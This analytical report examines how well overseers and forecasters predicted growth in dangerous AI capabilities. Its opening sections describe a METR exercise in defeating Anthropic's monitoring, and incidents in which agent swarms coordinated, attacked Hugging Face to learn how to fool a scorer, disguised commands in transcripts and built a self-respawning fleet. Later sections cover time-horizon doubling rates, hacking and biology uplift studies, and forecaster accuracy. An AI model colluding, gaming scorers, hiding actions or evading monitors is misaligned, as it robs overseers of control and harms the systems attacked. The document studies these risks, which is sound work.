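As part of the assessment, METR's David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a malicious model and trying to defeat the company's monitoring, and he succeeded with modest effort. Even so, according to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), he estimated that a model acting this way would be caught within a few days, or at most weeks, because it would need many actions to achieve anything meaningful. METR adds that monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also covered his notes and brainstorming,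 as they might with a model that reasons in writing.

The cases that came to light later allow a rough comparison.

| Case | Started | Somebody noticed | Activity ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first message board | 12 May | After about 14 days | After 54 days, when staff took the server offline |
| OpenAI's second message board | 8 July | After 11 days, from an alert about other actions | Staff began stopping the runs the same day |
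| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 incident | January | After about seven months | When the test run finished |

Rein's estimate looks reasonable for the OpenAI cases if "caught" means noticed, but too optimistic if it means stopped, since the first board lasted almost six weeks after staff saw it. Anthropic's January incident took far longer to notice than he expected, though it happened in an outside test that the monitoring he had examined did not cover.

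None of these cases is a true test of Rein's estimate. He was judging Anthropic's internal monitoring, not OpenAI's, and people had launched all of the agents in the table, so they were not rogue deployments by METR's definition. He also had in mind a model that was trying to avoid detection. OpenAI's agents made little effort to hide from people, so agents that tried harder to hide might go unnoticed for longer.

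### What surprised Ajeya Cotra

Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk led METR's risk report and later investigated the attack on Hugging Face. Few people were better prepared for what they found, yet Cotra wrote at the end of August that she had begun the investigation with a fundamentally incorrect idea of what had happened, and she listed five mistakes.

She had expected a few agents that had escaped separately, or helpers launched by a single agent, but about 1,200 agents had worked together. She had suspected that press reports of agents "leaving notes" for one another were garbled. She had thought the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers, but they did it mostly to learn how to fool the scorer. She was surprised that some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the others. She had also never seen agents make sophisticated efforts to cover up their misbehaviour, but in this case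 about 7% of the transcripts contained commands disguised as something else.

Most of these were mistakes about a past event, based on OpenAI's early and incomplete description, so they are not failed forecasts. But they do show what Cotra thought likely, and she said the incident was far more severe than she had expected. Her admission is fairly credible because hindsight bias tends to make people think they expected what happened.

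Cotra then made her own forecast in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*. She said that frontier agents might already be able to set up a covert and persistent rogue deployment inside an AI company, and that if not, it was "quite likely" they would be within six months, by about the end of February 2027, unless security improved dramatically.

Cotra's six-month forecast covers only the ability of AI systems to gain a hidden foothold. Some readers thought she meant that AI systems might seize power within six months, and objected that most routes to doing so would not exist by then. She had invited the confusion by writing that the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and she later added an explanation. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed her, shares much of her concern but thinks AI systems may not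 begin rapidly improving themselves until the 2030s. Cotra replied that a hidden group of agents could wait, though she accepted that slower progress would give people more chances to find it.

A more serious weakness is that she extrapolates from one jump. The July attack followed an unusual combination of a model trained for persistence, apparently impossible tasks and a shared server. In each of Anthropic's four incidents, an agent worked alone and did not try to coordinate with others. That may be because the agents had no way to find one another, but it may also mean that agents in general have not advanced as far as the July attack suggests. Rerunning OpenAI's model under different conditions would help test this, but Cotra says that is impossible at present because OpenAI has cut off access to the model, even for its own researchers.

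Her forecast will also be hard to score. It concerns what agents could do, so the absence of a known rogue deployment in February would not refute it. A successful deployment might also stay hidden. The fairest test would be to repeat Rein's exercise with the newest models and see how long they could avoid detection.

### Right about the direction, wrong about the size?

On severity, this description fits both overseers fairly well. Anthropic knew about the faults and says it underestimated their consequences. METR expected rogue deployments to become more robust. Four months after its assessment ended, agents inside Hugging Face had built what the company's technical report, quoted by Patel, calls a "self-respawning fleet" across 11 machines, and Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild a core cluster. But METR's account of the agents' weaknesses also proved accurate. Cotra describes the agents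 that attacked OpenAI's own systems on 19 July as so noisy that they gave themselves away.

The best evidence that the speed was underestimated comes from METR's later work inside Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi reports METR's finding that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. He says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The top of his range equals the bottom of METR's, so his error could be small.

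Several findings would count against the view that these overseers foresaw the risk growing but misjudged by how much. If Anthropic's internal documents from April showed that staff expected a break-in this severe within months, then their estimate was sound and they failed in how they responded. If Google and Meta saw no comparable growth, METR may have been roughly right on average, while attention went to the two companies where things went worst. If a new assessment showed that rogue deployments were hardly more robust than in March, METR would have overestimated the increase.

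METR tentatively planned to repeat the four-company assessment in late 2026, but no second report seems to have appeared by late November. It has instead published a narrower study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research and concluded that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

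## Have the measured growth rates of dangerous AI capabilities held up?

METR's November study belongs to a series that began in March 2025 with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). That paper proposed the time horizon as a measure of AI capability and estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. AISI and others have since used the same method to measure hacking ability. Most later estimates show faster growth, partly because AI progress sped up and partly because the evaluators changed their tests.

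### How evaluators measure a growth rate

METR pays professionals with an average of about five years' experience to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and uses an expert's estimate.

An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. A simple way to write the curve is

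chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. To find the 80% horizon, METR reads off the length at which the same curve passes 80%, which is always shorter. A horizon is an average over many tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

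The last step is to repeat this for successive models, plot the base-2 logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date, and fit a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per month, and the doubling time T is one divided by the slope.

Comparing two models gives a rough estimate of how fast horizons double. GPT-4 had a horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023 and o1 had one of 40 minutes in December 2024, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). That is 3.3 doublings in 21 months, or one every 6.3 months. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, which is one doubling every 3 months.

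The logarithm makes the doubling time immune to some errors. METR thinks its task times are probably too long, because the people it hires know less about each task than someone who does that work every day. If every task time were twice what it should be, every horizon would also be doubled, and the slope would not change. Among other criticisms, Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a small and biased sample of people on unrealistic tasks that a computer can score and where mistakes rarely carry a penalty. These are good reasons not to conclude that a model with an eight-hour horizon can do a day's work, but they would distort the doubling time only if the error grew with the length of the task or changed from one generation of models to the next. The first is quite possible, because METR has human timings for very few of its longest tasks.

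### METR's rate and its ceiling

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with a revised set of 228 and tested 14 models again. The doubling time measured from 2019 was still 196 days, which METR rounds up to seven months. It was 131 days measured from 2023, and 89 days measured from 2024.

On the old tasks, the last two figures had been 165 and 109 days. The doubling time therefore fell by about a fifth, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new set, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, which made the line between them steeper. METR considers the new set an improvement but admits that it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks. The margin of error on its 131-day estimate also runs from 107 to 161 days.

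The revised set had 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. Within weeks, METR was struggling to measure the best models. It estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice its estimate for GPT-5.2, the leader two months earlier. But as Lee points out, the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, which could mean anything from no progress since GPT-5.2 to an elevenfold jump. Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to estimate the limit of its ability. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

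METR published new results on 20 November (Kinniment et al.). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This is second-hand, but it allows a rough check of the January figures.

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Astra came out 283 days later. By then the horizon should have reached about 15 hours with a doubling time of 196 days, 24 hours with 131 days, and 48 hours with 89 days. A working week is about 40 hours, so the fastest rate came closest and the long-run rate fell short by a factor of nearly three. Early in the year, a METR researcher had already calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the older pace implied somewhat less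 than 20 hours by the end of 2026. The check is loose, because the November figure comes from a harder set of tasks and the 320 minutes also had a wide margin of error. Still, anyone who planned for 2026 with the seven-month figure would have planned for much weaker models.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR found that progress inside Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, as measured by the company's own index of benchmark results. That finding also points this way and comes from a different measure, but it covers only one company, and part of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals.

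### The rate for hacking

AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking changed even faster, from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Starting from there, the best models a year later would manage tasks of 45 minutes at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second. The two projections differ by a factor of 2.1 after one year and 4.3 after two.

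When AISI recalculated its February estimate leaving out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The drop from 8 months is therefore unlikely to be due to one lucky result.

By May two newer models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had "substantially exceeded" both trends. AISI said it was too early to tell whether this was an isolated jump or part of a new, faster trend. AISI could not settle the question with its tasks, because only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. With no failures on the longest tasks, AISI could not tell whether the model was slightly or vastly better than they required. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, nevertheless said that cyber capabilities were advancing much faster than the government had expected.

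The research firm Lyptus made a separate estimate by testing models on 291 tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Lyptus also found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. At the rate since 2024, a gain that large would take about ten months. An overseer who tests a model with a low token limit could therefore be most of a year behind an attacker who uses more tokens.

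The table collects the main estimates.

| Source of the estimate | Skill | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Mostly software | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Mostly software | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
| METR, November 2026, as relayed by Faisal | Mostly software | Recent models | About 3.6 months |
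| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | Up to November 2025 | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus | Hacking | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus | Hacking | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |

METR and Lyptus both get a shorter doubling time when they leave out the early years, which would not happen if capabilities had grown at a constant rate. AISI's estimate from METR's data, a doubling time of about 4 months since late 2024, fits the same pattern. An overseer's estimate of the doubling time can change by a factor of two depending on how much history it includes.

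The latest result on hacking does not include a doubling time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a simulated network with stronger security than the earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke through it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would not perform like this. AISI calls the results evidence of a rapid advance since April. They also weaken the objection that AI models can only break into poorly defended networks. But we cannot calculate how much better the Astra models are from a test that they always passed and GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

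Both of AISI's rates proved too slow within about three months. A company that had planned its defences around the 8-month figure would have prepared too slowly. The 4.7-month figure would have been little help, because it was an internal estimate, and AISI's May post reported it alongside the two models that had already exceeded it.

### Does the rate carry over to real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam uses AI companies' own research to argue that the benchmarks exaggerate both the level and the growth of AI capabilities. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person about 9 minutes in Google's research and 16 minutes in OpenAI's, after an adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. A projection from METR's benchmark would give task lengths 33 to 41 times as long. He adds that the task length for OpenAI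 grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied.

The difference in level does not by itself affect the doubling time, as explained above, but a difference in growth does. OpenAI's published data on growth are more mixed than Naam's headline. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents in October therefore did better on the longer tasks than agents in March had done on tasks half as long, so the length of research tasks they could handle at a given low success rate had more than doubled in seven months.

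The two claims are compatible. If we put OpenAI's figures into the formula for the curve, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths for the two groups, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling time of 5 months. The 80% horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes, a doubling time of about 19 months. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. This calculation is crude because it relies on a curve drawn through two points and extended to much shorter tasks, and researchers may have given their agents different work by October. Still, it shows how much the estimated doubling time can depend on the success rate an overseer picks. This dependence doesn't show up in METR's benchmark, where the 50% and 80% trends are very similar.

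The slow growth at an 80% success rate is probably the more relevant figure for a company that wants to hand work to an agent. It is less reassuring about hacking, because an attacker can usually try again, so an agent that fails at half its break-ins is still dangerous.

Research work is also a poor proxy for hacking. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. Since success varies this much between tasks at one company, there is no good reason to expect a growth rate measured on one skill to hold for another.

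### OpenAI's step from "High" to "Critical"

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework defines two capability thresholds for hacking. A model is "High" if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

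OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking on 5 February 2026, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex. It named GPT-6 Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, just under seven months later.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have published any forecast of that interval, but it did give shorter-term warnings. In December 2025 it said it was planning as though each new model could reach High, and on 7 August 2026 it said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. The first warning came about two months before the classification it concerned, and the second less than four weeks before. Both were about the next model or two, which a company can judge partly by looking at what it is already training, so neither required an estimate of how fast capabilities would grow over a year.

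The seven months are also a poor measure of speed. OpenAI applied the High level to GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model had reached it. If a later model was the first to reach High, the step from there to Critical took less than seven months. The levels also have no numerical distance between them, so we can't tell how many doublings separate them. A company assigns a level when it has a model to classify, so the date depends on its release schedule as well as on the underlying progress.

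AISI's December test gives some outside support for the classification, since Astra succeeded every time on a network that GPT-5.6 Sol never got through. The test does not show that Astra could get through a power company's network while staff were watching its systems.

For planning, the lack of a forecast matters more than the exact interval, because safeguards for a Critical model need to be ready when the model is. If a company expected the step to take two years and it took seven months, the company would have to rush the safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of its strengthened controls, which suggests that not all the controls were in place when it needed them. It is not known whether its staff had privately expected more time.

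### Biology has no growth rate yet

The evidence in biology is much less clear. OpenAI first applied its High level for biology in July 2025, to ChatGPT agent. That level means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this and was acting as a precaution.

That same summer, researchers were directly testing how much AI models help novices in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with the internet alone or with AI models as well. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together represented the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did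 not know who was in which group.

In the group with AI, 5.2% of participants completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main outcome, against 6.6% in the group with only the internet. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759). No individual task showed a significant difference either, though the group with AI had a higher success rate in four of the five. The gap was widest in growing cells, at 68.8% against 55.3% (p = 0.059). When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI reducing novices' chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

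The headline result rests on very few people, because the percentages imply that only four finished in one group of about 76 and five in the other. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a standard calculation shows that a trial of this size would have found a significant difference less than a third of the time. Hong and colleagues can reasonably conclude that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but they cannot rule out that the models doubled the small number who succeed. That possibility matters because the risk might need only one successful novice.

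AISI's results are more worrying. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers chemistry and biology as well as hacking. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that AISI found non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus when they had AI models as when they had only the internet. AISI's internal studies also suggest that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help. These findings do not necessarily conflict with the trial's, because the trial measured whether people could carry out the work themselves, and a novice following a good plan can still contaminate the cells. AI models may have removed the difficulty of planning but not the other obstacles.

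OpenAI added extra safeguards in 2025 as a precaution, claiming only that it could not rule out meaningful help from the model. The trial's upper estimate of 2.62 leaves that possibility open, so the result does not show that OpenAI overreacted. If the true effect was close to zero, however, the safeguards prevented little harm while causing the model to refuse legitimate questions from researchers.

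The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Its participants worked between June and August 2025, and by METR's measure the best models can now handle software tasks many times longer than the best models could then. Their help to novices need not have grown in proportion, because lab work also takes manual skill, which a better model cannot supply. But newer models may be better at working out from a description or a photograph why an experiment failed, which could help a novice in the lab.

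Calculating a growth rate takes at least two measurements made in the same way, and so far there is only one for novices using AI in a laboratory. No comparable trial with 2026 models seems to have been published. Applying the growth rate AISI measured for hacking to biology would be a guess, because software tasks give a model instant feedback and unlimited retries, while cells take days to grow. Repeating the trial with current models and enough participants to detect a doubling would give overseers a first estimate of how fast this risk is growing.

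## Do forecasters underestimate AI progress?

Where nobody has measured a trend, as in biology, overseers have to rely on judgement about how fast a risk will grow. Scored forecasts are the best evidence of how good that judgement is. Since 2021, forecasters have usually underestimated how quickly AI models would improve on tests, sometimes by several years. They have also overestimated a few things, including how well novices would do in a laboratory with help from AI. Their forecasts of test scores for 2025 were much more accurate than their early ones.

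### How to score a forecast

The usual measure for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. If a forecaster gives an event the probability p, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

where o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens.

If a forecaster gives each of ten events a 10% chance and one of them happens, she scores 0.81 on that event and 0.01 on each of the other nine, an average of 0.09. She is also well calibrated, meaning that the things she calls 10% likely happen about 10% of the time. One surprise in ten is therefore no evidence against her. If three of the events happen, her average rises to 0.25, the same as if she had answered 50% throughout, but it takes many questions to tell bad calibration from bad luck.

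Since March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large forecasting surveys, has also used a rescaled version of the Brier score called the Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that coin-flip answers score 50% on this index, perfect foresight scores 100%, and the ranking of forecasters stays the same.

Forecasters give a range for a quantity such as a test score, and about nine in ten results should fall inside their 90% intervals. Overseers should care more about the top of the range than the middle, because even a perfectly calibrated median is too low half the time.

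### A mathematics test in 2022

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, launched a contest in which professional forecasters could win money for predicting the best AI scores on four tests. One was MATH, a test of competition mathematics created by his research group, on which the best score was then 6.9%. The forecasters predicted 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and a little over 50% by 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the 2025 forecast was so high. His *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that the best score on 30 June 2022 was 50.3%.

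This was far outside the range the forecasters had thought likely. They also badly underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, where they predicted 57% and the best model scored 68%. Progress was somewhat faster than they expected on a video test, and somewhat slower on the fourth test, which measures whether models can recognise images altered to fool them.

The contest's website limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, which may have made them look worse than they were. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his forecast would have covered the MMLU result if he could have entered a wider range. He did not think it would have covered the MATH result. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected group, for a separate forecast without that limit, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance that the MATH score would exceed 50.3% even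 by 2026.

The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. If it had come out a day later, the forecasters would have looked far better for 2022, but they would still have been wrong about how soon models would reach 50%. Sudden jumps are common on new tests. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that the best score on a language test called LAMBADA had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who had checked such cases might have allowed for a jump on MATH too.

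Some people learned from the miss. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for the following June, and *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that both results were close to the middle of his range. Forecasters on the public website Metaculus did about as well, while those on the original contest platform missed again on MMLU. Steinhardt had previously thought that AI experts were even worse than professional forecasters, but he based this on casual conversations. Experts who register a forecast may be more accurate than those who offer an opinion in conversation.

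### Experts and superforecasters

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament directly compared experts in relevant fields with superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. It had 169 participants. When the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts in 2025, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened in AI.

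| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the olympiad question, the experts' forecast has a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' has 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have received for answering 50%. But these four outcomes should not count as separate mistakes, because the same general improvement in language models probably caused them all.

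The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but possibly because they expected more change in general. On green technology, the same tendency made them less accurate. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

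Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing would change and assuming that the current trend would continue. The institute explains that many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly. Assuming no change would have failed on the AI tests, however. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the trend rule. Accuracy on these questions did not correlate with participants' views on long-term catastrophe, so overseers cannot use it to decide whose warnings to believe.

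Some of the superforecasters' error came from outdated information. In the first round, around July 2022, they put the 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 at 55%. Steinhardt attributes the low estimate to their missing the jump to 50%, which happened at about the time they answered. By June 2023 the best score was already 69.6%.

### Wrong about the present in virology

The clearest case of forecasters misjudging what AI could already do comes from biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment failed, with answers that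 are hard to find online. Most respondents thought AI would first outperform the best team after 2030.

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to TIME. OpenAI's o3 matched the top virologists by April 2025, within a few months of the survey, so the respondents were wrong by at least five years. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* confirms that the researchers compared models with the team of virologists only after the survey had shown how important experts considered the result.

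Models had passed an easier version of the test much earlier. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, about ten months before the survey began, beat the median individual virologist. SecureBio, which created the test, discovered this only later and was surprised too. It is unclear whether any model before o3 would have matched the best team.

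This looks more like a mistake about what models could already do than about how fast they were improving. Many specialists may not have tried them. SecureBio asked some of the virologists who had taken part in its work whether they used AI models in their research, and all of them said no. Yet o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, while individual virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their expertise.

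The experts also put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team on the test. In a later survey, taken after o3 had matched that team, the median risk was again 0.3%. That survey had different respondents and defined the event slightly more broadly. Still, an overseer should not assume that people will raise their risk estimates fivefold just because earlier experts said such a result would justify it.

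### Too much faith in novices

For that later survey, described in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices before the results were known. Most respondents greatly overestimated how many novices would complete the three core tasks.

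| | Internet only | Internet and AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The superforecasters came closest this time, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Part of the error came from overestimating how well novices would do without AI. The virologists expected nearly a third of them to succeed, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Judging by the medians, the virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double the rate. The trial was too small to rule out a doubling, so it is stronger evidence against the predicted success rates than against the predicted benefit of AI.

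After seeing the result, respondents predicted that 7% of novices with AI models would succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. That is about one doubling in five years. The forecast may prove right, but this rate is much slower than the doubling times of months that evaluators have measured for software and hacking.

### Better forecasts for 2025

By 2025, at least one group of forecasters had become quite good at predicting AI test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of that year.

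| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
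| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The organisers recruited mainly through X and an AI newsletter. Half of the respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the group's forecasts of fast progress are unsurprising. But respondents who expected that to happen after 2030 forecast about as accurately as the rest, so a belief in short timelines does not explain the forecasts' accuracy.

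Among the tests, respondents' forecasts were furthest off on hacking, which matters more to overseers than most of the other subjects. Some respondents did not extend the existing trend. Others misjudged companies rather than AI, expecting them to avoid publishing high scores that might attract scrutiny.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. Their median estimates were 60% for hacking, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Epoch AI goes too far in concluding that forecasters underestimated how much models help novices with biology. Respondents were forecasting OpenAI's classification rather than its models' abilities, and OpenAI first raised the biology level only as a precaution.

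### The expert panel in 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks scientists, economists, industry leaders and superforecasters for new predictions every month. In one survey, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The survey closed on 20 December 2025. Soon afterwards the institute reported that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, which the median expert had not expected until the end of 2030.

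The forecast for 2026 was too low, but the test set had very few problems. A reader commented that it contained only 15, so the forecast amounted to about two solved problems, and GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three different problems, so anyone who considered their combined results would have started from 20%.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest 80% time horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert predicted that it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6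 minutes. More than four-fifths of the rise that the median expert predicted by the end of the year had therefore happened within three weeks of the survey opening.

The experts' median almost exactly matches what METR's long-run doubling time of seven months would predict, though they may not have calculated it this way. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023, about 4.3 months, would have given a prediction of nearly 6 hours.

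They also expected progress to slow down. The median expert predicted an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030. Starting from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026, even a seven-month doubling time would reach eight hours by the autumn of 2027. The superforecasters predicted 2028, so they expected faster progress than the experts on this question, whereas in the 2022 tournament they had expected slower progress.

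The question about the end of 2026 does not close until 31 December. If GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a working week, as The Information reported in November, the best 80% horizon has probably passed all three medians. But the report seems to be about the 50% horizon, so this is still uncertain.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

Other forecasters have overestimated AI progress. AI 2027, by Lifland and his co-authors, describes a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and then improve rapidly. When the authors graded their predictions for 2025, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had described, though they later revised that figure upward. At 65%, developments that the scenario placed 12 months ahead would take about 18 months. A company that followed the scenario's schedule would have prepared early and might have spent money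 or restricted useful products before it needed to.

On Metaculus, the date by which forecasters expected "weakly general AI" moved later. They may have overestimated progress, but a date can also move later without a mistake. If forecasters think an event has the same chance of happening every year, then after a year without it they expect to wait as long as before, so their date moves a year later. A date that moves later by more than the time that has passed is better evidence that they overestimated progress.

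### Test scores and effects in the world

One possible explanation is that forecasters underestimate how well AI will score on tests and overestimate what it will do outside them. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, similarly says that models become impressive at the rate optimists predict but useful only at the slower rate sceptics predict. The novice trial and the small rise in public concern both fit this explanation.

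The revenue forecasts do not fit this explanation. The forecasters expected about half of the three companies' actual annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Some of that error came from an outdated starting figure, because annualised revenue was already about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would double or triple within a year, when it grew by a factor of about 4.8. Even tripling from the right figure would have given only $19.2 billion. The same respondents predicted most of the test scores fairly well, which does not fit the explanation either.

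Another possibility is that forecasters overestimate progress that depends on people, who change slowly, as with manual skill or public opinion, and underestimate what companies can expand quickly. This fits the cases better, but there are only a handful, and it is easy to find a pattern afterwards. If it is right, forecasters probably underestimate hacking too, because an agent that can break into a computer does not have to wait for a person to learn how.

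### Which errors come to light

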